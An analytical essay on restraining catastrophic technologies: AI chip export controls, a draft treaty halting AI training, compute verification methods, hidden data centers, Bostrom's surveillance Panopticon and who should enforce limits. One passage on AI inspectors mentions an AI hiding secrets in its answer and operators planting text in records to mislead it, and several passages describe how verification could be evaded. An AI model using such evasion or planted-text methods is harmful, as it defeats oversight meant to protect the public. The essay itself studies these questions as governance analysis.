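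But a small group can also benefit from a large company's model through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities and took 3 percent of the computing to train. A limit that lets a few leaders keep advancing will therefore also reduce the computing others need to follow them.

### Why nobody can recall a released model

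Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Better algorithms alone also cut the price of running a model of fixed ability about 3.2-fold a year, according to an estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. When inspectors confiscate uranium, its owner no longer has it, but someone who hands over a model's weights may have kept another copy. If 10,000 people download a model and the authorities destroy 99.9 percent of the copies, ten are left, and each owner can make thousands more.

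Keeping a model private doesn't fully solve this. When developers train a large model, they place copies of its weights on many chips and save versions along the way, so an employee could have taken a copy before inspectors arrived. Barnett, of MIRI, calls proof of deletion an unsolved problem. Even an honest government could not show a rival that it had destroyed every copy.

Limits on chips therefore have to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model. Once one is trained, the limits would have to cover every small cluster able to run it.

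### American export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but has repeatedly changed the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed them for certain chips in January 2026, so that officials review license applications case by case instead of presuming they should be denied. In guidance issued in May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that exporters still need a license to supply companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

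A stricter rule took effect on November 19. It covers remote use as well as shipments, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters need a license if they know that chips will go to a data center that gives such companies more computing power than roughly 760 H100s, an Nvidia chip released in 2022. Because of the risk that chips will be diverted, the rule also requires licenses for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

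The same rule formally abolished a January 2025 control on exporting some models' weights, which the government had already said it would not enforce.

These controls make it slower and more expensive for Chinese companies to train frontier models. They don't stop Huawei from making its own chips, and many chips are smuggled in despite them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The controls also don't cover American companies or anyone who downloads a finished model.

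These limits are also not the kind of common rule that a pluralist order needs, since one state imposes them on others while it continues to build more powerful systems itself. On Nozick's account, that state might owe compensation to the communities it restricts.

### A draft treaty to halt training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty, which would apply the same limits to everyone. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10^24 calculations and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train, so nobody could train another model on that scale, though people could keep using existing ones.

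Outside monitored sites, nobody could gather more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they would need about two years to reach the banned level. But 1,000 communities with 16 chips each could reach it in 17 hours if they could link all 16,000 perfectly. They can't yet, but Barnett warns that companies are publishing better ways to train a model across scattered sites.

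Better algorithms would weaken the cap too. If they improved threefold each year, the cap would have to fall from 16 chips to one within two and a half years to give the same protection, or within little more than a year if they improved tenfold. The draft therefore also bans research into more powerful general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues think such a ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research.

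The research ban faces a version of Szilard's dilemma, because a detailed list of forbidden topics would show outsiders where to look. For medium-sized training runs, the draft suggests a list of approved methods instead, which reveals much less. Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

The treaty could stop its members from openly training more powerful models, but a member might still run a secret program. The treaty would not bind states that refused to join, although the coalition could deny them chips, impose sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues concede that they can't predict how well the treaty would prevent secret programs or training by non-members, and that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

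The treaty also does not address dangers that already exist. It would not prevent someone from using today's AI to make a pathogen, and it permits existing models on the assumption that they are safe enough. That assumption is harder to make now that OpenAI has rated two of its models "Critical" for cyber capability than it was in November 2025. As governments wait, such a treaty would leave increasingly powerful models in use.

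### Shared control of computing

Some proposals would let training continue under joint control. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarizes one of them, Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race. They would pause in 2035, when AI matched top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips, and all training would take place in audited clusters.

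Full pooling would go further by moving all frontier training into a single international project. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project as one possible condition for ending the halt they propose. One precedent is discouraging. Many Manhattan Project scientists wanted international control of atomic energy after the war, but governments largely ignored them.

Pooling would remove much of the incentive to race and would make it harder for any one state to build a dangerous model in secret. It would not affect a small group running a downloaded model. It would also leave communities outside the project dependent on those inside for access to the most powerful AI, which could become a new way of controlling them.

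Even a successful pause becomes harder to maintain because chips keep accumulating. In Gan's model, a country that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has just stopped. Two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months, so the leader would have less than half as long to notice cheating and respond.

With Gan's illustrative numbers, the agreement remains worthwhile for both countries for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, still far short of Plan A's five years, and doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The exact figures depend on the assumed costs and benefits. In the model, agreements are also harder to maintain between equals. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. An order of many equally strong communities would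 therefore have very little time to respond to a violation.

### What the delay is worth

As long as limits on chips, materials and knowledge work, they restrict most people very little. A monastery, a commune and a free-trading city could live much as before without enriched uranium, a virus's DNA or thousands of AI chips, but a community devoted to AI research would lose far more.

The value of the delay depends on how much protective work people complete during it. In the earlier example of refitting buildings, the yearly risk falls steadily from 1 percent to zero during the work. Suppose limits on inputs also cut that risk by 90 percent for the first five years. If the work takes ten years, the limits reduce the total chance of devastation from 5 percent to below 2 percent. If the work takes fifty years, they reduce that chance only from 22 to 19 percent.

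The limits also have to start before the danger is obvious. Barnett points out that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. Communities would have to accept restrictions based on a forecast that some of them would reasonably dispute.

An authority could try to make the limits last longer by tightening them, but if a few chips, and eventually a home computer, could do what once took 10,000 chips, it would have to inspect people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think doing so would be wrong even if it worked.

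## What surveillance would have to detect, and how much privacy it could leave

How closely an authority has to watch people depends on how much space, equipment and help it takes to make a weapon. A uranium enrichment plant is hard to hide from satellites, but nobody outside a house can tell whether someone is growing a pathogen in the kitchen. The table separates three levels of surveillance.

| What the authority watches | Weapons that call for it | What it looks for |
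|---|---|---|
| Large facilities | Uranium bombs, AI models that take thousands of chips to train | Heat, power lines, cooling equipment, large shipments |
| Communities | Pathogens that need a laboratory, AI models that run on a few chips | Orders for DNA and equipment, laboratory records, small groups of chips |
| Every individual | "Easy nukes", pathogens that one person could grow at home, dangerous models on home computers | What people say, type and do with their hands |

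A weapon moves down the table as it becomes cheaper to make. Epoch AI's best guess implies that within about two and a half years, ten chips will be able to do the work that takes 10,000 today. If that is right, a training run that satellites could find today will soon be detectable only by an inspector inside the building. Mirror bacteria would move down abruptly once someone had made the first one.

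Bostrom suggests that societies might begin with intermediate measures, such as tracking important materials, monitoring scientists inside laboratories and protecting whistleblowers. He warns that they would work against only some weapons, and perhaps only for a time. If anyone could make a weapon from ordinary materials, the authorities would have to watch everyone to prevent it.

### The High-tech Panopticon

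Bostrom imagines such a system, which he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". The original Panopticon was a prison designed by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham so that a guard could watch any inmate at any time. In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions.

1. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound.
2. AI software works out what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.
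3. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
4. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag, ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.
5. If the wearer ignores repeated warnings, the police may make an arrest.

People may take off the tag only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation. AI and human supervisors monitor the officers. Encrypting a message would not keep it private, because the cameras would capture what people type and read. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways a government could use the system.

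He calculates that monitoring the whole world at about $140 per person a year would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. For 8 billion people, the total is $1.12 trillion. He thinks falling technology costs may soon make the $140 price possible, but does not present it as the cost when he was writing. At that price he expects the system to save money overall, since it could nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

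Bostrom also argues that the system may have to be built before anyone needs it, because building it would take many years and a new weapon might appear with only hours or days of warning. He imagines a leading laboratory publishing a paper and a blogger then explaining how anyone could use the result for mass destruction. A society could prepare by building the system early and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that someone could simply switch on to oppress people, but he replies that a careful project in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one in a crisis. That reply holds only if the careful project keeps its safeguards during the crisis.

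Bostrom also concedes that stronger control at home may worsen conflict between states, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. This concession matters more for an order of many communities. Surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he finds it equally plausible that, without a reliable way to settle international disputes, it would do more harm than good. Suppose the yearly risk of devastation is 1 percent, half from individuals and half from communities' collective decisions. If the Panopticon eliminated the risk from individuals but doubled the risk from communities, the total would still be 1 percent.

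### Eight million false alarms

Suppose 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotters, which is Bostrom's rate of one in a million. A system that catches 99.9 percent of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else would miss 8 plotters and flag 8 million innocent people. Jailing everyone it flagged would mean jailing about a thousand innocent people for every plotter, ten times the ratio Bostrom thinks a frightened public might accept.

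Whether eight missed plotters are too many depends on the weapon. Eight plotters would reach the threshold for civilizational devastation only if they killed an average of 150 million people each. With "easy nukes" they might destroy eight cities, and civilization would survive. If the weapon is a pathogen that can kill billions from one release, a single missed plotter is too many. A system that misses eight on average has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of missing none. To reduce the chance of missing anyone to 1 percent, the system could miss no more than about one plotter in 800,000.

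A second stage of checking helps innocent people more than it helps prevent attacks. If it examines only people the first stage flagged, it can clear innocent people, but it can't find plotters the first stage missed, and it will wrongly clear a few of the plotters the first stage did flag. The table compares several rules, assuming that all checks have the same error rates and fail independently.

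| Rule for flagging someone | Innocent people flagged | Plotters missed, on average | Chance of missing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 8 million | 8 | 99.97% |
| Both of two checks | 8,000 | 16 | nearly 100% |
| Either of two checks | 16 million | 0.008 | 0.8% |
| Any two of three checks | 24,000 | 0.024 | 2.4% |

The last rule greatly reduces both kinds of error, but it requires everyone to undergo all three checks. It also depends heavily on the checks failing independently of one another. If one plotter in 10,000 knew a trick that defeated every check, such as working under a blanket, the system would have about a 55 percent chance of missing at least one plotter no matter how many checks it added.

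Bostrom mentions another kind of second stage, in which 100 randomly chosen citizens watch each suspicious feed with the wearer's identity hidden. The authorities receive the feed only if at least ten think it needs investigating. Suppose each citizen independently has a 5 percent chance of voting to investigate an innocent person and a 30 percent chance of voting to investigate a plotter. The panels would then clear about 97 percent of the innocent people and almost no plotters, leaving about 230,000 innocent people under investigation. But citizens who share a prejudice don't make independent mistakes, so a religious ritual that looks sinister to most outsiders would get at least ten votes every time.

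False alarms also add up over time. If the system wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of people every day, the average person would hear from a freedom officer about every three years. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing the alarms would take about 170,000 officers worldwide, each working eight hours a day. The world could afford that, but the interruptions would continue throughout everyone's life.

Watching fewer people would prevent most false alarms. Righetti estimated that 981,000 people could make a dangerous virus if AI coached them. A system that monitored only those people would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them, while monitoring everyone in the world would wrongly flag 8 million. This works only while making a weapon requires skills or equipment that identify who could make it. Bostrom considers tagging only "individuals of heightened concern", which would spare most of the population but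 miss any plotter who wasn't on the list.

### Structured transparency

Even a very accurate system would leave a record of everyone's private life. Structured transparency aims to avoid this through technical and institutional designs that let an inspector learn the answer to an agreed question and nothing else. A bomb-sniffing dog, for example, can indicate whether a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is inside.

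*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) identifies three obstacles to doing this with ordinary records. Once an inspector has a copy of a record, its owner can no longer control what happens to it. It is also hard to prove one fact without revealing others. For example, showing a driver's license to prove your age also reveals your address. Hiring a trusted third party to look at the records only adds another person who knows what they contain and has to be watched.

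They break the solution down into five requirements. If inspectors want to know whether a laboratory holds a banned strain of a virus, these would be:

- Input privacy: whoever runs the check can't read the laboratory's records.
- Output privacy: nobody can work backward from the answer to learn anything else about the laboratory.
- Input verification: the inspectors can confirm that the records are genuine.
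- Output verification: both sides can confirm that the check ran correctly.
- Flow governance: nobody can change the question without the consent of everyone who has a stake in it.

The engineer Eric Drexler, who suggested the term, applies it to domestic security in *Security without Dystopia*. In his sketch, AI systems behind a security barrier search large amounts of data for signs of hijackings, bombs or bioterrorism, and can report only what identifies a specific threat. Human investigators may ask a limited number of questions about a case. They can get more information if there is strong evidence of a serious threat, much as a court grants a subpoena, and sensitive steps require several independent people to use their keys. The number of questions must be limited because 33 yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one person among 8 billion.

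States have already used cruder versions. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect missile sites a limited number of times and left their silos visible to satellites. This revealed enough to confirm compliance with treaties while keeping many other things secret. Other safeguards work after the fact. Brin (2016), a novelist who also writes on privacy, describes an Estonian rule that requires the government to tell citizens who has looked at their records, and officials to explain why if asked.

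Structured transparency works best when the question is narrow. Checking whether a freezer contains a particular strain, for example, gives a definite answer and reveals little else. But nobody can list every weapon that someone might invent, so a system meant to stop all of them would have to determine something as broad as whether a person is preparing mass destruction. To do that, the AI would have to observe nearly everything the person did and then make a judgment that others could not easily check.

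Privacy technology also doesn't make the purpose of surveillance legitimate. An authority could use the same methods to find out which households own a forbidden book, without learning anything else about them. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the tools are "morally agnostic" and that the people who design a system may have different ideals from the people under surveillance.

### Provably beneficial surveillance

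Nielsen proposes a more ambitious goal, which he calls provably beneficial surveillance. Such surveillance would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. By "provable" he means mathematical proof where possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He prefers this goal to provably safe AI, which works only if the people who build powerful AI want it to be safe.

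Nielsen is hopeful because people have hardly tried to do better. Past surveillance systems mostly served the regimes that built them, had little outside oversight and no competition, and gave few tasks to organizations with different motives. He is also surprised that Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency have done relatively little harm to individuals, given that Apple knows far more about him than East Germany's secret police knew about most citizens. This is weak evidence about a system with the power to arrest people, and Nielsen doesn't offer any of the four as a model.

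In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) asks whether surveillance can protect people without relying on a trusted authority, and answers, "Not with current understanding." He has not worked out a design, but one of the two promising techniques he mentions is screening DNA orders while they remain encrypted, which would keep customers' designs private. Encrypting the list of dangerous sequences as well would ease Szilard's dilemma for known pathogens, because screening would not show anyone which sequences to make.

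The other technique is a physical zero-knowledge proof, which lets inspectors confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning its design. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons reach one detector. The owner secretly loads that detector with 700 counts beforehand, so the total is 1,000. Every other detector has its own secret starting number, chosen so that a genuine warhead brings it to 1,000 too, while a fake gives different totals. To prevent cheating, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on a warhead already known to be genuine and which to use on the one being inspected.

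### One inspection, from question to answer

An agreement on AI would need something similar for computing. A natural question for an inspector is whether a data center has run only the work its operator declared. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a way to answer it for a data center that serves a language model to customers. It relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash alone. The inspection goes as follows:

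1. Both sides make sure that every cable between the AI chips and the outside world passes through a gateway device.
2. The gateway evens out the timing of messages and overwrites the spare parts of their labels, because the operator could hide information in either. Both sides contribute to the random numbers it uses, so neither can choose them.
3. The gateway computes a hash of each message and sends only the hashes to the inspector. A splitter in the optical fiber gives the operator a copy of that signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
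4. The operator stores the original messages.
5. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The operator has to send the matching messages to a separate, secure cluster, which confirms that they produce the same hashes.
6. The secure cluster runs the declared model again on the same inputs and compares the results. The inspector learns only whether they match.

The number of samples needed doesn't depend on how much traffic there is. If a fraction f of the records is false and the inspector checks k of them, then:

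chance of catching a false record = 1 − (1 − f)^k

With 3,200 samples, an inspector has a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in 1,000. If the operator falsifies only one in 100,000, the chance falls to 3 percent, and the inspector would need about 320,000 samples to raise it to 96 percent again.

The design makes it difficult to get the results of a secret computation out of the data center unnoticed, but it does not stop the computation from running. Repeating a computation is also a weak point, because AI models can give slightly different results each time they run, and an operator could hide information in those differences.

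The secure cluster must also process an operator's secrets without revealing them. There are several ways to do this, and each has a drawback.

Encrypted computation lets computers work on data that nobody can read. Suppose three communities want to know how many vials of a dangerous strain they hold in total. Each splits its number into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one part and gives one to each of the others. Each community then adds up the three parts it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the total, and nobody learns another community's number. More complicated questions require much more computing or many more messages, and running a large AI model this way would be very slow.

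Secure hardware is faster. It runs the agreed program in a sealed part of a chip, which also produces a signed record of what ran. But both sides have to trust the chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite research that found no single method can rule out sabotage by a highly capable adversary during design or manufacture, and nobody can patch such a flaw afterward. They therefore designed their gateway so that neither side has to trust the other's processors.

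An AI inspector could read all of an operator's records, report a single finding and then be erased. This would suit questions that are too vague for a fixed program, such as whether a research project is aimed at making a weapon. The operator would have to be sure that the AI wasn't hiding secrets in its answer, and the inspecting party would have to be sure that the operator hadn't planted text in the records to mislead the AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this approach as promising but underexplored, and dependent on progress in AI capabilities and safety. It predicts that governments will rely heavily on low-tech methods if they need verification soon.

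### What worked by the end of 2026

The gateway was still a design in 2026, though Cankaya and colleagues expected that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. A simpler method had worked in an experiment. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of its current. He trained a program to recognize the current when the chip was idle or answering users' requests, and had it raise an alarm at anything else.

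On the day of the test, the program caught all 188 episodes of hidden training that counted toward the result, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Because it learned only what permitted work looks like, it could detect disguises it had never seen. Earlier programs that learned from examples of forbidden training did much worse against some unfamiliar disguises, detecting as few as 43 percent of cases in one study.

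One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if the rate held, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore most of them by responding only when many chips raised an alarm together, as they would during a large training run. Kimpson also used a very small model and did not test whether an operator could fool the sensor by adjusting the disguise.

A more serious weakness is that the program needs recordings that contain only permitted work as a baseline, but it makes them on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson mixed 90 seconds of training into 28 minutes of the recordings that set the alarm level, the program completely missed one form of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

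Inspectors may also be able to check where chips are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends having trusted servers send signals to a chip and time its replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away. These location checks reveal nothing about what the chip is doing, so they are much less intrusive than reading an operator's files. Using them first to enforce export controls would also test them for use in later AI agreements.

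Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, inspectors could tell types of missile apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable measurement shows whether an AI system is dangerous. Inspectors might therefore confirm that a data center is running the model its operator declared without anyone knowing what that model could do.

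### Sites that nobody declares

All these checks depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of an AI agreement to fail as dangerous work requires less computing. Satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but they may miss smaller ones. A hidden site could therefore hold 600 times the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty allows outside monitored sites, and satellites might still miss it.

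Epoch AI has located facilities holding about 15 percent of the world's 20 million or so advanced AI chips, though it looked only for large facilities. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that the many data centers smaller than 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing.

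*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a government could hide as many as 100,000 H100 chips under the sea, but that repairs during a training run would be extremely difficult. Hiding a data center in an old mine would be easier, and hiding it in an ordinary industrial building easier still, since deliveries and staff there would attract no attention.

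Inspectors would therefore need help from people and records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests visiting suspicious buildings, getting information from companies that supply specialized data center equipment, and checking building plans for hidden rooms. Whistleblowers can also expose small sites, but fewer people work there who could report them. If each worker has a 1 percent chance of reporting a hidden site in any year, a site with five workers has only about a 5 percent chance of being exposed that year.

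Hidden chips would become less of a problem if the authority tracked every new chip from the factory, because the hidden stock could only shrink as chips wore out. The authority could not do the same for laboratories, because much of the equipment for making a pathogen is already used in medicine and research. A laboratory also needs neither 10 megawatts nor a special building, so finding an undeclared one would depend even more on suppliers, neighbors and colleagues.

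### How people live when someone is watching

Surveillance changes what people do even when nobody misuses it. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles dropped immediately after Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 how much internet traffic the US government was monitoring. Reading those articles was legal, and hardly any of the readers had reason to fear arrest.

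Closer surveillance may do lasting damage. Economists who compared parts of the former East Germany found that places where the Stasi had more informants still had lower trust and incomes after reunification. This is evidence against Bostrom's suggestion that effective surveillance could increase social trust. But Stasi informants were often friends and colleagues of the people they betrayed, and a camera everyone knows about might affect people differently. No society has tried anything like freedom tags, so the effect of wearing one for life is unknown.

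Bostrom himself expects that people who believe everything is on record might become "more guarded and blandly conventional". *Surveillance and free expression* summarizes legal scholar Neil Richards's argument that people need privacy when they read and browse in order to think freely. This matters for a pluralist order because a new community usually begins as a private conversation among a few people whose ideas others find strange. If being watched keeps them from talking, the community never forms, even though no rule forbids it.

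The three levels of surveillance would affect different ways of life.

Watching large facilities would hardly affect a monastery, a commune or a free-trading city. Only a community devoted to building frontier AI or enriching uranium would have to change much, and it could keep many of its secrets if methods like the gateway worked.

Communities that avoid outsiders would be harder to inspect. An enclosed convent might refuse to admit inspectors, and a town that lived by its trade secrets might fear spies. Many of these conflicts have practical solutions. The convent could accept female inspectors of its own faith, and a village with no electricity could show from the outside that it wasn't running AI chips. An isolated people who wanted no contact could not agree to inspections, but they would be very unlikely to have a virology laboratory. If people reject inspection on principle, the question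 is whether others have a right to inspect them anyway.

Watching every individual would end some ways of life. Old Order Amish communities restrict electronic devices and object to posing for photographs, so they could not wear the tags, however well the software protected their privacy. A Catholic priest could not let a device record confessions, even if several people had to agree before anyone could listen. Structured transparency would do more for people who object to being seen by strangers, such as women who uncover their hair only at home.

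Tags would also let the common authority discover that a community was holding someone by force, which Alexander's UniGov might otherwise never learn. But if the community's leaders had access to the recordings, they could spot anyone planning to leave and pressure them to stay.

At the two less intrusive levels, the authority can leave many communities alone because they have little worth inspecting. If anyone could make the weapon at home, everyone would have to wear tags, including the Amish, because plotters would move to any community that didn't require them.

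## Who enforces the limits, and how much pluralism remains

A common authority has to run the inspections, judge the findings and stop any community that breaks the rules. It could be one dominant power, a few great powers acting together, a federation whose members bind and inspect one another, or AI systems built to carry out a treaty. No such enforcer exists yet, so the speeds in the table are rough guesses.

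| Enforcer | Who can stop a violator | How quickly | If the enforcer fails or falls into the wrong hands | What communities may still decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant power | That power alone | Hours or days | Nobody else can replace or resist it | Whatever the dominant power allows |
| A few great powers | The powers, when they agree | Days, or never if one of them protects the violator | The others can resist, unless they collude | Most internal matters, but not the limits themselves |
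| A federation | A majority of members | Weeks, or days if they plan ahead | Members can withhold their forces, but may split into hostile blocs | Everything outside the agreed limits, plus a vote on the limits |
| AI systems under a treaty | The AI, within the powers the treaty gives it | Seconds to hours | One flaw could affect everyone at once | Everything outside the treaty, if they can still amend it |

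Requiring several parties to agree makes wrongful force less likely, but it can let more violators escape. Suppose each party independently has a 90 percent chance of voting to stop a real violator and a 10 percent chance of voting to attack an innocent community.

| Who must agree | Chance of stopping a real violator | Chance of attacking an innocent community |
|---|---|---|
| One power | 90% | 10% |
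| Both of two powers | 81% | 1% |
| All of five powers | 59% | 0.001% |
| Any three of five members | 99% | 0.9% |

A majority of five does better than a single power on both counts, but only if the members judge independently. If three of them always vote together, they are effectively a single dominant power.

### The case for concentrated power

The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that offense-dominant weapons make concentrated power necessary. Neither defense nor deterrence works once many communities have such a weapon, so an authority with a decisive advantage over everyone else has to stop it from spreading before it becomes cheap.

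The author expects the American and Chinese governments to take over the first laboratories that build superintelligence. The two governments could then seize control of the AI supply chain and require every later system to serve their joint goals. Ordinary people could still use advanced AI once the authorities had restricted its dangerous abilities. A medical system, for example, might invent new drugs but refuse to design a pathogen.

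The author also thinks most people might live well under such rulers, because generosity would cost the rulers very little. If AI made the world economy a thousand times larger, paying all 8 billion people $100,000 a year would take about 0.7 percent of it. Not every ruler would have to be generous, because one who cared about the public and had catastrophic weapons could threaten to retaliate against any others who tried to take the public's share, much as North Korea deters the United States.

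Suppose there are ten rulers, each with an independent 50 percent chance of being generous enough to pay for everyone. The chance that none is generous is only about 1 in 1,000. But if each also has a 10 percent chance of wanting to oppress the people under his control, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one does, and his weapons would protect him from the other nine. A commenter on the post similarly objects that many people want to dominate others more than they want to help them. In reply, the author concedes having given too little weight to rulers who want bad outcomes.

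The commenter also argues that the public gets political rights only when it can threaten the powerful, and that firearms led to democracy because a peasant could learn to shoot a knight. The author replies that China had gunpowder from the ninth century and several successful peasant revolts, yet remained a monarchy for another thousand years. The author thinks democracy spread because industry made ordinary people's work more valuable. That explanation may be more accurate, but it weakens the case for trusting the rulers, because if AI does nearly all the work, ordinary people lose the economic value that the author credits with winning them their rights.

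The commenter concludes that cheap weapons that favor attack over defense should spread so that the public can keep its rulers in check. But this would also arm the apocalyptic residual, whom no ruler or neighbor could deter.

Even a generous ruler might not leave communities free. He could give every monk and communist a large income but close the monastery and break up the commune, which would fail the second test.

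### One dominant power, or several

A dominant power could act fastest, because it would need nobody's consent. Bostrom writes that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, it would in theory suffice for one superpower to become strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. He adds that this need not involve "only fully legitimate means".

Reaching that position could itself cause a catastrophe. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, the international relations scholar Craig considers how the United States might do it. The country could develop a combination of offensive nuclear forces and missile defenses capable of overcoming the Chinese and Russian arsenals, then invite both countries to join its order or face defeat. Craig warns that this would carry tremendous risks of nuclear war. AI might offer a less violent route, but rivals who anticipated it would have reason to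 sabotage the effort.

Once in place, a dominant power might pass the first test by preventing devastation caused by anyone outside its government. But it would have little protection against a reckless leader or a disloyal official with access to its weapons. It would fail the second test even if it treated communities well, because their freedom would depend on its continued goodwill.

If a few great powers enforced the limits, they would not have to conquer one another, and if one fell to a tyrant, the rest could resist. But each might protect its friends from enforcement. In the late 1980s the United States kept certifying that Pakistan had no nuclear device, largely because it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Pakistan tested its first bombs in 1998. Such a delay in enforcement is more dangerous when the weapon can copy itself.

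As long as they cooperated, the great powers could pass the first test against small groups, because together they could control most of the chips, materials and suppliers. They would still have their own weapons, so war between them would remain a danger. On the second test, they would probably leave most communities' customs alone because they would have little reason to interfere. But those communities would have no vote on the limits and nobody to appeal to if the great powers colluded.

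### A global authority as a catastrophic risk

Bostrom warns that better surveillance could help a despotic government survive a rebellion, or let an intolerant majority impose its beliefs on everyone. He also warns that global governance could reduce useful competition between states and create a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or interest group took over a world government, that government might forbid the experiments that would show people a better way to live. A world government would also be remote from the people it governed, so it might seem less legitimate, become slow and bureaucratic, or serve the public interest less well.

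A single world authority makes political failure much harder to escape. Suppose a country has a 0.5 percent chance each year of falling to a tyrant. Among 200 countries, about one a year would fall, but its people could flee to the others, and the others could help to free it. If one world authority ran the same risk, it would have a 39 percent chance of falling within a century, with no free country left outside it. If that authority also cut the yearly risk of devastation from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the chance of devastation within a century would drop from 63 to 10 percent. Whether the lower risk of devastation justifies the risk of tyranny depends largely on how long the tyranny would last, because survivors of a disaster that killed 15 percent of humanity could rebuild, but people might never escape a world tyranny.

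Some critics of Bostrom argue that a strong global authority would itself be a catastrophic risk. They point out that states caused the events that came closest to his threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 percent of humanity, and the Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's population. By the critics' estimate, the Soviet Union and Communist China together probably killed more than 100 million people, equal to over 3 percent of the world's population in 1960.

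The critics expect a global authority to behave badly even if it sincerely wants to protect humanity. It must stay in power to do its work, so it has reason to crush dissent, blame unpopular groups for its failures and suppress inventions that could strengthen a rival. It would also want the technologies it forbids to everyone else. Bostrom mentions that a global institution might keep nuclear weapons in case someone rearmed, and in his High-tech Panopticon, an AI that watches everyone is linked to armed police.

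The critics also doubt that an authority able to solve a problem would do so. Many governments subsidize fossil fuels instead of taxing them, because the industries that benefit lobby harder than the people who pay. A world government could spread the cost of such a subsidy over billions of people, each of whom would lose too little to object. The critics would rather rely on fast, open technological progress to supply a defense against each dangerous invention, although this fails if the defense arrives too late.

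The critics' argument from history is strong against the High-tech Panopticon but much weaker against limited inspections. The Mongols killed people in wars of conquest, which a world authority might prevent once it existed. The Soviet and Chinese governments controlled food, property and speech, and an agency that inspected laboratories and data centers would control none of these. The critics also accept that closer international policing of a few technologies, such as nuclear weapons, could reduce the risk.

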